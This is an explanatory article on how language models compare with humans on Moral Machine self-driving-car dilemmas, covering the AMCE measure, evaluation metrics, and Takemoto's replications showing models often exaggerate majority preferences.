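# How language models exaggerate the strength of majority moral preferences in dilemma studies

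## The Moral Machine experiment and how it measures preference strength

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers have given these models moral dilemmas that many people had already answered, and compared the two sets of choices. The models often favour the same side as most people, but they tend to favour it more heavily, so their answers lose much of the disagreement found among people. Much of this work takes its dilemmas, statistics and human data from one online experiment, the Moral Machine.

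*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the Moral Machine website with a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes suddenly fail. If the car stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it will crash and kill its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. The respondent must choose one of the two outcomes. Someone who puts the young first, or who thinks jaywalkers have accepted a risk, will let the car stay on course, while someone who thinks passengers should bear the dangers of their own vehicle will make it swerve.

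When a scenario set humans against pets, people chose to spare the humans roughly 80% of the time. A language model with an equally strong preference would also spare them in about 80% of scenarios, while a model that exaggerates the preference might do so in 95% or 100%. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had stronger preferences than people did for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the law-abiding over lawbreakers.

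### The human experiment

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016 and was presented as a game. Awad and colleagues used it to collect 39.61 million decisions, in ten languages, from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a drawing of each outcome and clicked on the one they preferred. They could also open a written description of who would die, which was hidden by default. Each session had 13 dilemmas. Each side of a dilemma had one to five characters from a set of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

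Twelve of the 13 dilemmas tested six attributes of the characters, with two dilemmas for each: species, age, gender, physical fitness, social status and number. For a species dilemma, a program drew one to five pairs of one pet and one human, then put all the pets on one side and all the humans on the other. For gender, it matched each character with a counterpart, such as a female athlete with a male athlete. Three further attributes varied at random: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether a group was inside the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. These combinations produced about 26 million scenarios. The thirteenth dilemma was fully random.

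Randomisation lets a researcher separate the effects of the attributes. In the dilemma above, age, legality and position all differ, so a researcher cannot tell from one answer which of them mattered. Over millions of answers, however, elderly characters stand in the car's path and jaywalk as often as young ones, so any difference in how often people spare the two groups must come from age. This is an example of conjoint analysis, in which people choose between options that differ in several attributes and the analyst uses their choices to estimate the weight of each attribute.

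People's strongest preference was for sparing humans over pets, at roughly 0.6 on the scale explained below. Sparing more lives and sparing the young (0.49) came next. The preferences after that, in descending order, were for sparing people who crossed legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians rather than passengers. The weakest was a slight preference for letting the car stay on course, at 0.06. Some of these labels are narrower or broader than they sound. The status figure compares only executives with homeless people, because Awad and colleagues dropped the scenarios with doctors, pregnant women and criminals to get a cleaner contrast. "Young against old" includes children against adults and adults against the elderly.

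### From choices to a number, and back to shares

Each value is an average marginal component effect, or AMCE. Each side of each dilemma counts as one observation, scored 1 if the respondent spared that group and 0 otherwise. The AMCE of an attribute is the average score of groups with one version of it (young, say) minus the average score of groups with the other (elderly), averaged over everything else that varied. An AMCE of 0.49 for age means that young groups were spared 49 percentage points more often than elderly groups.

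This is easy to misread as "49% of people preferred the young". The design of the dilemmas gives the correct conversion. In the data behind the main results, every species dilemma put humans on one side and pets on the other, and the respondent spared exactly one side. Let *p* be the share of choices that spared the humans. The share that spared the pets is then 1 − *p*, and

AMCE = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so that *p* = (1 + AMCE) / 2.

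The same holds for the other attributes, because the analysis of each one used scenarios that set its two versions against each other. The legality analysis, for instance, used only scenarios in which one group of pedestrians crossed legally and the other illegally.

| AMCE | Share choosing the favoured side | Minority share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.06 (people, staying on course) | 53% | 47% |
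| 0.49 (people, sparing the young) | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

The last column, the minority share, matters most for the comparison with language models. It is the percentage of answers that go against the majority's choice. When the AMCE rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the majority grows by 15 points and the minority share falls from 20% to 5%, a drop of three quarters.

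The conversion depends on each dilemma setting the two groups against each other. Suppose that half of the species dilemmas had set humans against humans or pets against pets. In those dilemmas a group's chance of survival is one half whatever its species, so they contribute no difference, and the AMCE falls to half of 2*p* − 1 even though nobody's preferences have changed. Awad and colleagues later added a small proportion of such like-against-like scenarios but left them out of the main results, because including them on an equal footing would halve five of the nine effects. Scenario design also mattered in the fully random dilemmas, where a lone cat's chance of survival was only 0.16 below a lone adult's because the opposing side could hold almost anyone. An AMCE measures preference strength within a particular set of scenarios, so a model's value is comparable with the human one only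 if the model faced scenarios built in the same way.

A choice between humans and pets has only two options, but the difference in group size can be one, two, three or four characters, and the preference for the larger group grows with that difference. Awad and colleagues therefore report an effect for each difference, as well as an average that is close to the effect of two extra characters. Takemoto's chart comparing language models with people marks the human effect for four extra characters, the strongest of the four, but plots each model's average over all group sizes. Comparing these two values understates how much the model exaggerates the human preference.

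### What an average leaves out

An AMCE of 0.6 for species corresponds to 80% of choices. It does not follow that 80% of people would spare the humans. Three quite different populations could produce the figure:

- 80% of people always spare the humans and 20% always spare the pets.
- Everyone wavers, and spares the humans with a probability of 80% each time.
- Everyone follows the same rule, such as sparing humans unless some other feature of the scene outweighs it, and the exception happens to apply in 20% of scenarios.

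In the last of these populations nobody disagrees with anybody about any particular dilemma. Yet the AMCE is the same in all three.

Repeated answers from the same person can help distinguish fixed disagreement between people from wavering within each person. Each session had two dilemmas about species. Suppose 80% of all answers spare the humans. If people are fixed in their views, 80% of them will spare the humans twice, 20% will spare the pets twice, and nobody will do one of each. If everyone wavers independently, 64% will spare the humans twice, 4% will spare the pets twice, and 32% will do one of each. The published AMCEs merge these patterns into one number. It is also hard to look up how people divided over one exact species dilemma, because there are about 3.5 million such dilemmas, counting the random attributes, and only some six million decisions, or fewer than two per dilemma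 on average.

Some researchers have analyzed individual respondents' answers. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* uses data from 51,122 users who answered all 13 dilemmas, and builds a moral profile for each by counting how often that person's choices followed or disregarded a given principle. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) describes a statistical model that estimates each respondent's personal weights for the different considerations from a limited number of answers. Both projects start from the premise that people follow different principles. Some respondents may have followed a very simple one, such as "let the car always go onward", a rule that Awad and colleagues mention. Such a person has an AMCE of 1 for staying on course and about 0 for species, age and the rest. The tiny overall effect for staying on course suggests that few respondents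 followed this rule, unless a similar number always swerved.

The distinction matters for any comparison with a language model, because a model is more like one respondent who has answered thousands of dilemmas than like a crowd. A single model has no direct counterpart to disagreement between people, so its AMCE can fall below 1 only because its answers vary across scenarios or are partly random.

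The global average also combines countries whose preferences differ in strength. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a cluster of Latin American countries and countries with French influence. In the open country-level data, Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, found the weakest preference for sparing more lives in Japan, at 0.374, which is still a majority of about 69% by the conversion above. All 130 countries in the data leaned the same way on number, age and status. The direction of these three preferences is therefore much more certain than any one figure for their strength, but the language model studies depend on the strength.

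### Who answered

Respondents found the website themselves and chose to play, so they were not a random sample. Of those who filled in an optional survey, about 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues tested how much this mattered by reweighting the American respondents to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The effects barely changed, except for the preference for pedestrians. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check assumes that, for example, the older women who played resemble those who did not, and the team ran it only for the United States. They advise policymakers against treating the data as definitive evidence of what societies prefer.

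In another check, Awad and colleagues found that respondents who opened the written description of a dilemma showed larger effects than those who looked only at the drawings, and they concluded that the headline figures may be underestimates. Small drawn figures are easy to misjudge, and misjudgements pull every AMCE towards zero. Language models in these studies get the dilemma in words, with each character and fate spelled out. Some of the difference in preference strength between people and models could therefore arise because people saw less clearly what they were choosing between. It is hard to know how much, since the people who opened the description may also have been more careful.

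### What they were allowed to answer

The Moral Machine makes respondents choose between two outcomes, with no option to answer "it makes no difference" or "toss a coin". Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this format produces preferences for unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with one question per attribute. About half had to choose between two groups, while the rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. Among participants forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, whereas 97.9% of those offered the equal-treatment option chose it. In the group offered that option, it was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives or fewer.

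Participants might have liked the third option only because its wording left out the killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare the law-abiding in the legality dilemma. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants said they would rather allow a car on the road that ignored personal features than one that used them.

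Awad and colleagues (2020) replied in the same journal. They accepted that their users could not state a preference for equality outright, but pointed out that users who wanted the car to ignore age could ignore it themselves, and that the age effect would have vanished if millions had done so. They also argued that "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" describes the same policy as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" but sounds far better. Even the milder rewording in the second study had lowered the share of people choosing the equality answer by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

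Their best evidence was unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After a session, users could set a slider for each attribute, with the midpoint standing for equal treatment, and 585,531 people had moved at least one. The most common position was away from the midpoint for species, number, age and legality, and at the midpoint for gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course. Only status showed a clear conflict, with users favouring high-status characters in the dilemmas but asking for equal treatment on the slider. One weakness of this test is that the sliders started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have kept people near those choices.

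The two sides are closer on gender and fitness than the exchange suggests, since many people favor one group when forced to choose but would rather not choose. Age remains in dispute because about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and the elderly treated equally, while the slider data suggest a preference for treating them differently.

Bigman and Gray's forced-choice results also show how much the strength of people's preferences can depend on the form of the question. They say that their forced condition closely matched the Moral Machine, and the preferences did run in the same direction. But 87.7% saving women converts to an AMCE of about 0.75, while the preference for women was among the weaker ones in the Moral Machine. A crash scene with several features gives people reasons to choose that a bare question about men and women does not. A language model could therefore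 look extreme or moderate depending on which of these two human results a researcher compares it with. A fair test gives the model the same kind of scenario and the same two options that people had. This can show whether the model's forced choices are as divided as people's, but not what either would choose if a tie were possible.

### How a language model gives an answer

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same dilemma.

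The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At a temperature *T*, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one, so temperatures below 1 make the most likely answer even more likely. If a model gives "spare the humans" a probability of 80% and "spare the pets" 20%, the split becomes 94 to 6 at a temperature of 0.5, and at zero the software always takes the more probable answer. Part of a model's apparent certainty can therefore come from a setting outside the model. Even at temperature zero, the AMCE can be below 1, because the more probable answer may be to spare the pets in some scenarios and the humans in others. Takemoto left the temperature at each model's default.

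The probabilities depend on how developers trained the model. They first train it to predict a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but is poor at following instructions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example conversations and, usually, people's choices between pairs of replies. The dilemma studies mostly test post-trained models. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) chose these versions wherever possible because base models often give unreliable replies to conversational questions.

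## Why a model can agree with the majority and still misstate its strength

Researchers score how closely a model's choices resemble people's in several ways, and two scores applied to the same answers can rank models in opposite orders. Most of these scores measure direction, strength or spread.

The simplest way to compare a model's preferences with human ones is by direction. The researcher checks whether the model's average marginal component effect (AMCE) for an attribute has the same sign as the human one, or whether the model's most frequent answer to a dilemma is also the most frequent human answer. The strength of either preference doesn't affect the result.

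Strength scores compare the sizes of the model's and people's preferences. Moral Machine studies often use the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between the model's value and the human value for each attribute. Takemoto calculates this distance across nine AMCEs and treats it as a measure of a model's overall alignment with people. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) uses six attributes and records each preference as a share of choices. A gap between two AMCEs is twice the gap between the corresponding shares, so a distance of 0.6 means different things in the two studies.

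Spread is how answers divide among the options. One measure is the minority share. Another is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which for two options is 1 at an even split, 0.72 at 80 to 20, 0.29 at 95 to 5, and 0 when every answer is the same. Entropy does not measure direction, so a model that spares the pets 80% of the time has the same entropy as people who spare the humans 80% of the time. Total variation distance compares the two sets of answers. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the human share for each option. With two options, it equals the difference in either option's share, so shares of 95% and 80% give a distance of 0.15.

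Some studies appear to calculate a model's minority share against the model's own majority choice instead of the human one. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports the percentage of answers that did not go to "the majority choice". This figure is low even for a model that consistently disagreed with most people about one attribute, which suggests that the majority in question is the model's own. Under that method, a model that always picks the unpopular option scores 0%, the same as one that always picks the popular option.

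Strength and spread differ on single dilemmas, though with two options they can look like the same quantity because every AMCE converts into a share. Suppose people split 80 to 20 on every dilemma about humans and pets, while a model gives one fixed answer to each dilemma, sparing the humans in 80% of them and the pets in the rest. Both AMCEs are 0.6, so the model matches the human strength exactly, but its answers to any one dilemma never vary. The total variation distance between the model's answers and people's is 0.2 where the model spares the humans and 0.8 where it spares the pets, or 0.32 on average. Detecting this takes many human answers to the same dilemma, which the Moral Machine data rarely contain, so studies built on them mostly measure strength.

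### Two invented models

The table shows made-up AMCEs for four attributes. The minority share is the average over the four.

| | AMCEs | Signs matched | Distance from people | Minority share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | | 0 | 31.3% |
| Model A | 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 4 of 4 | 0.78 | 11.9% |
| Model B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 | 3 of 4 | 0.26 | 37.5% |

Model A matches the direction of people's preferences better, but Model B is closer on their strength and spread. Model B gets only the direction of the last attribute wrong, and the error is small in practice because people choose one side 55% of the time and the model chooses it 45% of the time. Model A favours the same side as people but chooses it 75% of the time, which is twice as far from the human figure.

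Adding a middle category reduces the problem but does not remove it. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, classify human and model answers as for breaking a moral rule, against it, or ambiguous if the share in favor lies between 40% and 60%. A model then counts as agreeing with people when both are ambiguous. The two invented models tie at three out of four on this score, because Model A misses the ambiguous attribute and Model B gives 60%, which counts as ambiguous, where people give 65%. The score still ignores differences within a class, so a model at 99% would count as agreeing with people at 61%.

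Reversals also occur in real data. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested models of 8 to 70 billion parameters from the DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 generation on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot replies. They asked the models either for the percentage of people who would give a label or for the most likely human label, with ten sampled answers. Stated percentages were closer to the human split in 92.5% of the comparisons, but better at predicting the majority label in only 28.3%. Part of this reversal is unsurprising, because asking for the most likely label tells the model to leave out the minority.

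### Why correlation misses a uniform inflation

A natural way to compare two lists of preferences is to correlate them. The usual (Pearson) correlation subtracts each list's average and divides by its standard deviation before comparing the lists. Adding the same amount to every value in a list, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, therefore doesn't change the correlation.

Multiplying the human values above by 1.5 gives 0.9, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.15. These correlate with the original values at exactly 1, although the minority share on the first attribute has fallen from 20% to 5%. Subtracting 0.35 from every human value also leaves a correlation of 1, but two of the four signs are now wrong. Models A and B correlate with people at 0.996 and 0.994, so this score barely distinguishes them. A high correlation shows that a model's stronger preferences tend to be the ones that are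 stronger in people. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) similarly object that correlating model answers with survey percentages cannot establish that the frequencies match.

Correlating a model's disagreement with people's disagreement also fails to show whether the model gets the amount right. Ni and colleagues use this correlation to test whether a model is less certain about items that divide people more, which is useful for flagging contested cases. But in their example, 40% and 50% of people apply a label to two items, while the model predicts 10% and 20%. The correlation is perfect, yet the model understates the disagreement on both items.

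### Why majority agreement rewards uniform answers

Let *p* be the share of people who choose the more popular of two options, so *p* is above one half, and let *q* be the share of a model's answers that choose it. Draw one person and one model answer at random. They agree if both choose the popular option or both choose the other, so the probability of agreement is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1).

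Since 2*p* − 1 is positive, agreement rises linearly with *q* and is highest when *q* = 1, where the model always gives the majority answer and agrees with a random person with probability *p*. A model that matches the human split agrees with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

When 80% of people choose the majority answer (*p* = 0.8), a model that always gives that answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, while a model that reproduces the human split agrees 68% of the time. Their total variation distances from the human split are 0.2 and 0, so the model with the better agreement score has the worse distribution. Two randomly chosen people also agree 68% of the time, so the model that always gives the majority answer agrees with people more often than they agree with one another. Its advantage is (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when people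 split 75 to 25 and is zero when they are evenly split or unanimous.

Many benchmarks replace the human answers with a single majority label before scoring. This increases the advantage of a model that always gives the majority answer over one that matches the human split. If 80% of people choose the majority answer (*p* = 0.8), the first model scores 100% and the second scores 80%. If the researcher also reduces each model's repeated answers to the most frequent one, both models score 100%.

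*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 short moral questions, each labelled by three people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all released in 2025, matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of questions, and pairs of human annotators agreed 88.1% of the time. Matching a majority is easier than matching an individual, so these similar figures don't show that the models were as close to people as people were to each other. With three annotators and two labels, 88.1% agreement between pairs implies that roughly 18% of questions split two to one, and that each annotator matched the majority about 94% of the time. The 94% figure slightly favours the annotators, because their own votes helped make the majority. Neither the models' scores nor the annotators' show whether a model would give divided answers if asked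 the contested questions repeatedly. Machidon and colleagues' own objection to agreement scores is that models and people often gave different moral grounds for the same verdict.

### What a distance adds together

Since majority agreement cannot detect exaggeration, it may seem safer to rely on distance. But a distance grows whenever a model differs from people, whatever the difference is. To see what lies behind it, first code each attribute so that the human value *h* is positive, and call the model's value *m*. There are three possible kinds of error:

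- a sign error, if *m* is below 0;
- an excess in the right direction, if *m* is above *h*;
- a shortfall in the right direction, if *m* is between 0 and *h*.

Each attribute's squared gap goes into one of these groups, so the group totals add up to the squared distance. Three more invented models show how much this grouping matters. Model C matches people exactly on three attributes and strongly reverses the remaining one. The second model flips a coin for every choice, and the third always chooses the majority's side.

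| | AMCEs | Distance | Sign errors | Excess | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Model C | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, −0.68 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Always the majority | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.31 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 |

Models A and C are equally far from people for opposite reasons, and only the excess column measures exaggeration. The coin-flipper has no moral preferences, yet it is much closer to people than the model that always sides with the majority. So when a study reports that one group of models is closer to people than another, the improvement could be in any of the three columns. Jin and colleagues broke their distances down by attribute and found that GPT-4o mini (2024) was far from people mainly because its choices were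 close to all-or-nothing, whereas the remaining gap for Llama 3.1 70B (2024) was mostly due to gender.

A model also has more room to exaggerate weak preferences than strong ones, because an AMCE cannot go above 1. It can overshoot a human value of 0.6 by at most 0.4, but a value of 0.1 by as much as 0.9. In the last row of the table, nearly half of the squared distance comes from the attribute that people care about least. A large total excess may therefore mean that a model has turned people's weak preferences into firm rules, rather than that it is especially extreme in its preference between humans and pets.

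Sign errors are less reliable evidence of disagreement when the human preference is weak, because they can easily arise by chance. If a model faces 100 independent dilemmas about an attribute, the standard error of its AMCE is about 0.1, so a model whose true AMCE is 0.1 will get a negative estimate about one time in six. Chance errors also tend to increase the measured distance between model and human preferences, because squared gaps cannot cancel out.

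### Comparing whole distributions

Researchers can instead compare the full split of answers on each dilemma. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it is as likely to give any particular answer as that population is. They recommended comparing distributions because researchers often compared only average responses. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) introduced a score for this called distributional alignment. It is the total variation distance averaged over questions and groups of people, so a lower score means a closer match.

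Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, criticise earlier evaluations for looking only at majority opinion. They took 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum, prompted each model once for every human judgment of a dilemma, and compared the shares of human and model judgments that found the behaviour acceptable. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, use everyday requests for advice and report two scores. Directional alignment requires the human and model shares to fall on the same side of 50%, and the distributional gap is the absolute difference between the shares. They point out that matching the human distribution guarantees directional alignment, but a directionally aligned model can still be overconfident.

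These distances never reach zero in practice, because both the human and model answers are samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues had ten human choices and 20 model answers per scenario. If the wider population were evenly divided, a model that matched it perfectly would still show a gap of about 15 percentage points on average. Meister and colleagues estimated the distance that sampling alone produces directly, by drawing 30 answers from the human distribution, and got 0.115. A reported gap is little evidence of a real difference unless it is well above the distance expected from sampling alone at that sample size.

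The result also depends on how the researcher obtains the model's distribution. Meister and colleagues told a model the bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to heads and tails were far from the coin's bias, but it did much better when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages. So a model can describe a split that its single answers do not reproduce, and a study should not treat stated percentages as evidence of how varied a model's choices are.

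A model can fail even when its distance from the human answers is small. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. An option such as tossing a coin could easily disappear this way. In another of their examples, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model imitating each group reverses the figures. The overall distance is zero because the combined human answers and the combined model answers both split evenly, but the distance for each group is 0.6. A model could similarly match the Moral Machine's worldwide averages and still be wrong about individual countries.

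## Moral Machine replications with 4, 52 and 75 language models

Kazuhiro Takemoto, of the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan, has put Moral Machine dilemmas to language models in three studies, the second with Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad. The studies tested four models, then 52, then 75 configurations. All three used the same prompt, the same way of generating scenarios and the same nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs), and compared the models with the worldwide human averages. The shared method makes the results easy to compare, but a fault in it would affect all three studies. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, object that the answer labels and unbalanced scenarios may have shaped the results.

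### Four models from 2023

Takemoto's 2024 study is now dated, since all four of its models are from 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the versions OpenAI released on 13 June of that year. PaLM 2 was the model behind Google's Bard chatbot. Takemoto also used the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta offered as a free download. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.

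A program generated 50,000 scenarios under the same constraints as the human experiment and wrote each as two short texts, "Case 1" and "Case 2", which listed who would die and who would be spared. Takemoto tested GPT-4 on only 10,000 of them because of its price. The files released with the study, *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), store every dilemma as two rows in the same 41-column format as the human data, so Takemoto could calculate the models' AMCEs with the code Awad and colleagues had published for the human data.

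Visitors to the Moral Machine clicked on the outcome they found more acceptable, whereas the models were asked which case was "better for autonomous driving". The second wording sounds more like a request for a general policy, and people might also answer more uniformly if asked for one. Takemoto did not test this wording on people, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

Unlike the website's visitors, models can also decline to choose. Takemoto discarded every reply that did not clearly pick a case. GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer to 47,457 of 50,000 scenarios and GPT-4 to 9,502 of 10,000, or about 95% each. PaLM 2 answered all but 11 of its 50,000. Llama 2 answered about 80%. A larger Llama 2 chat model, with 13 billion parameters, answered almost none, and Takemoto left it out.

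Discarding replies could make a model's preferences look stronger than they are if it mainly declines dilemmas in which its preference is weak. For GPT-4, this effect is too small to matter much. Its AMCE for sparing humans over pets was above 0.9, so it spared the humans in more than 95% of its valid answers. Even if it declined 5% of these dilemmas and would have spared the pets in all of them, the share sparing the humans would fall only to about 90% and the AMCE to about 0.8, still well above the human 0.6. Llama 2 is missing 20% of its answers, so by the same reasoning each of its AMCEs could lie anywhere in a range 0.4 wide, and its weaker preferences could have either sign.

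GPT-4's three strongest preferences were for humans, larger groups and the law-abiding, and all three were stronger than people's. GPT-3.5 most strongly favoured larger groups, humans and women. All the models except Llama 2 favoured pedestrians over passengers and women over men more than people do. They also mildly favoured the less fit over athletes, whereas people favour athletes. Llama 2 was roughly neutral between humans and pets, and slightly favoured men and lawbreakers.

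Takemoto concluded that language models may make "more uncompromising decisions" than people. GPT-4's results fit this description well, but those of the other three models fit it only partly, because each also had preferences that were weaker than people's or opposite to them. Takemoto suggested as one possible cause that training often rewards confident predictions, but the study did not test this.

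PaLM 2 differed most from people, and Takemoto examined two of its unusual preferences, for smaller groups and for less fit people. He selected scenarios in which both groups were pedestrians, there were no traffic signals and the car went straight ahead, then asked the model to explain its choices. The explanation was often that the choice would result in fewer deaths. This was false in both kinds of dilemma, because the two groups were the same size in the fitness dilemmas and the model had saved the smaller group in the others. A stated reason is not a reliable guide to what produced an answer, but these replies suggest that some of PaLM 2's apparent preferences were mistakes in reading the scenario, and that a negative AMCE can come from miscounting rather than from an unusual morality.

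### Fifty-two models from 2023 and 2024

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, kept the four earlier results and added 48 models. The additions included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5, Google's Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, and open models from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 3 series and Google's Gemma. The newest came out in late 2024. Most of the expensive models answered 10,000 scenarios, and o1 answered 5,000.

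With this many scenarios, chance has little effect on the results. If the scenarios were spread evenly over the six character attributes, a model that answered 10,000 of them faced about 1,700 dilemmas on each. The standard error of an AMCE is then at most about 0.025, or 0.035 for o1, while many of the gaps between models and people are 0.3 or more.

The human values are a bigger source of uncertainty. The article's text rounds them to one decimal, not always consistently. The human preference for the law-abiding is 0.3 in one place and 0.4 in others, and the preference for larger groups is 0.6 or 0.7. The preference for women is 0.1 almost everywhere but 0.3 in the passage on Claude. The table shows the ranges, with a dash where the text gives no number.

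| AMCE for sparing | People | GPT-4 (March 2023 to January 2024) | GPT-4o, most versions (2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet, 3 Opus and 3.5 Haiku (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| larger groups | 0.6 to 0.7 | above 0.9 | 0.7 | – |
| the young | 0.5 | – | 0.2 | – |
| the law-abiding | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | – |
| people of high status | 0.3 | – | – | −0.3 |
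| the fit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| women | 0.1 (once 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 | −0.4 |

GPT-4 is the clearest case of exaggeration. Its choices barely changed between March 2023 and January 2024, and its preferences were stronger than people's on five of the eight dimensions. People spared pets over humans in about 20% of their choices, while GPT-4 did so in fewer than 5%. People spared passengers over pedestrians 45% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

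GPT-4o's preferences on group size and gender matched people's, where GPT-4's had been too strong, but its preference for the law-abiding rose to 0.8. Its preference for the young was 0.2, much weaker than people's. This means it spared the younger group about 60% of the time, while people did so about 75% of the time.

Several other models did not exaggerate the preference for humans over pets, the standard example of exaggeration. The Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored 0.5 to 0.6, almost the same as humans. GPT-3.5's preference for humans over pets fell from 0.7 in its earlier versions to 0.2 by January 2024. Over the same period, its preference for the law-abiding fell from 0.7 to about zero.

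### Preferences that ran the other way

In the last column of the table, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured passengers, the less fit and people of low status, whereas the human majority favoured the opposite in each case. Two other models from the same company, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, favoured pedestrians at 0.5 and the law-abiding at 0.7. Knowing a model's developer therefore doesn't help much in predicting its preferences. Neither does knowing its place in the product range, since each group contains a Haiku and a Sonnet.

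Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller commercial models, reversed its preference between versions. The preview and version 001 had an AMCE of −0.7 for pedestrians, which means that they spared the pedestrians in about 15% of dilemmas. The next version, 002, had an AMCE of 0.7 and spared them in about 85%. People spare them about 55% of the time, so the update took the model from 40 points below the human share to 30 points above it. Version 002 favored pedestrians, as people do, but much more strongly.

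Small open models had the oddest reversals of human preferences. The 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 slightly favoured sparing pets over people, as did Vicuna 13B, an older model derived from Llama 2. The 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 had an AMCE of −0.4 for larger groups, which means they saved the smaller group about 70% of the time.

For fitness and status, bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that models favour groups they might treat as vulnerable. This is plausible because GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini and the three Claude models all favoured the less fit, which would be unlikely if they were merely confused. GPT-4o's weak preference for the young also fits. But a wish to protect the vulnerable does not explain why a model would save fewer people, and PaLM 2's false explanations suggest misreading as a better explanation. The reversals probably include both principled departures from the majority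 and misreadings, which cannot be distinguished from an AMCE alone.

### What the distances are made of

The GPT-4 family's preferences were closest to people's, at a Euclidean distance of 0.6 to 0.8 across the nine AMCEs, and the January 2024 version was the closest of all. The distance was 0.7 to 0.8 for the Llama models with 70 billion parameters, 0.9 to 1.0 for GPT-4o, and 1.2 for Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus.

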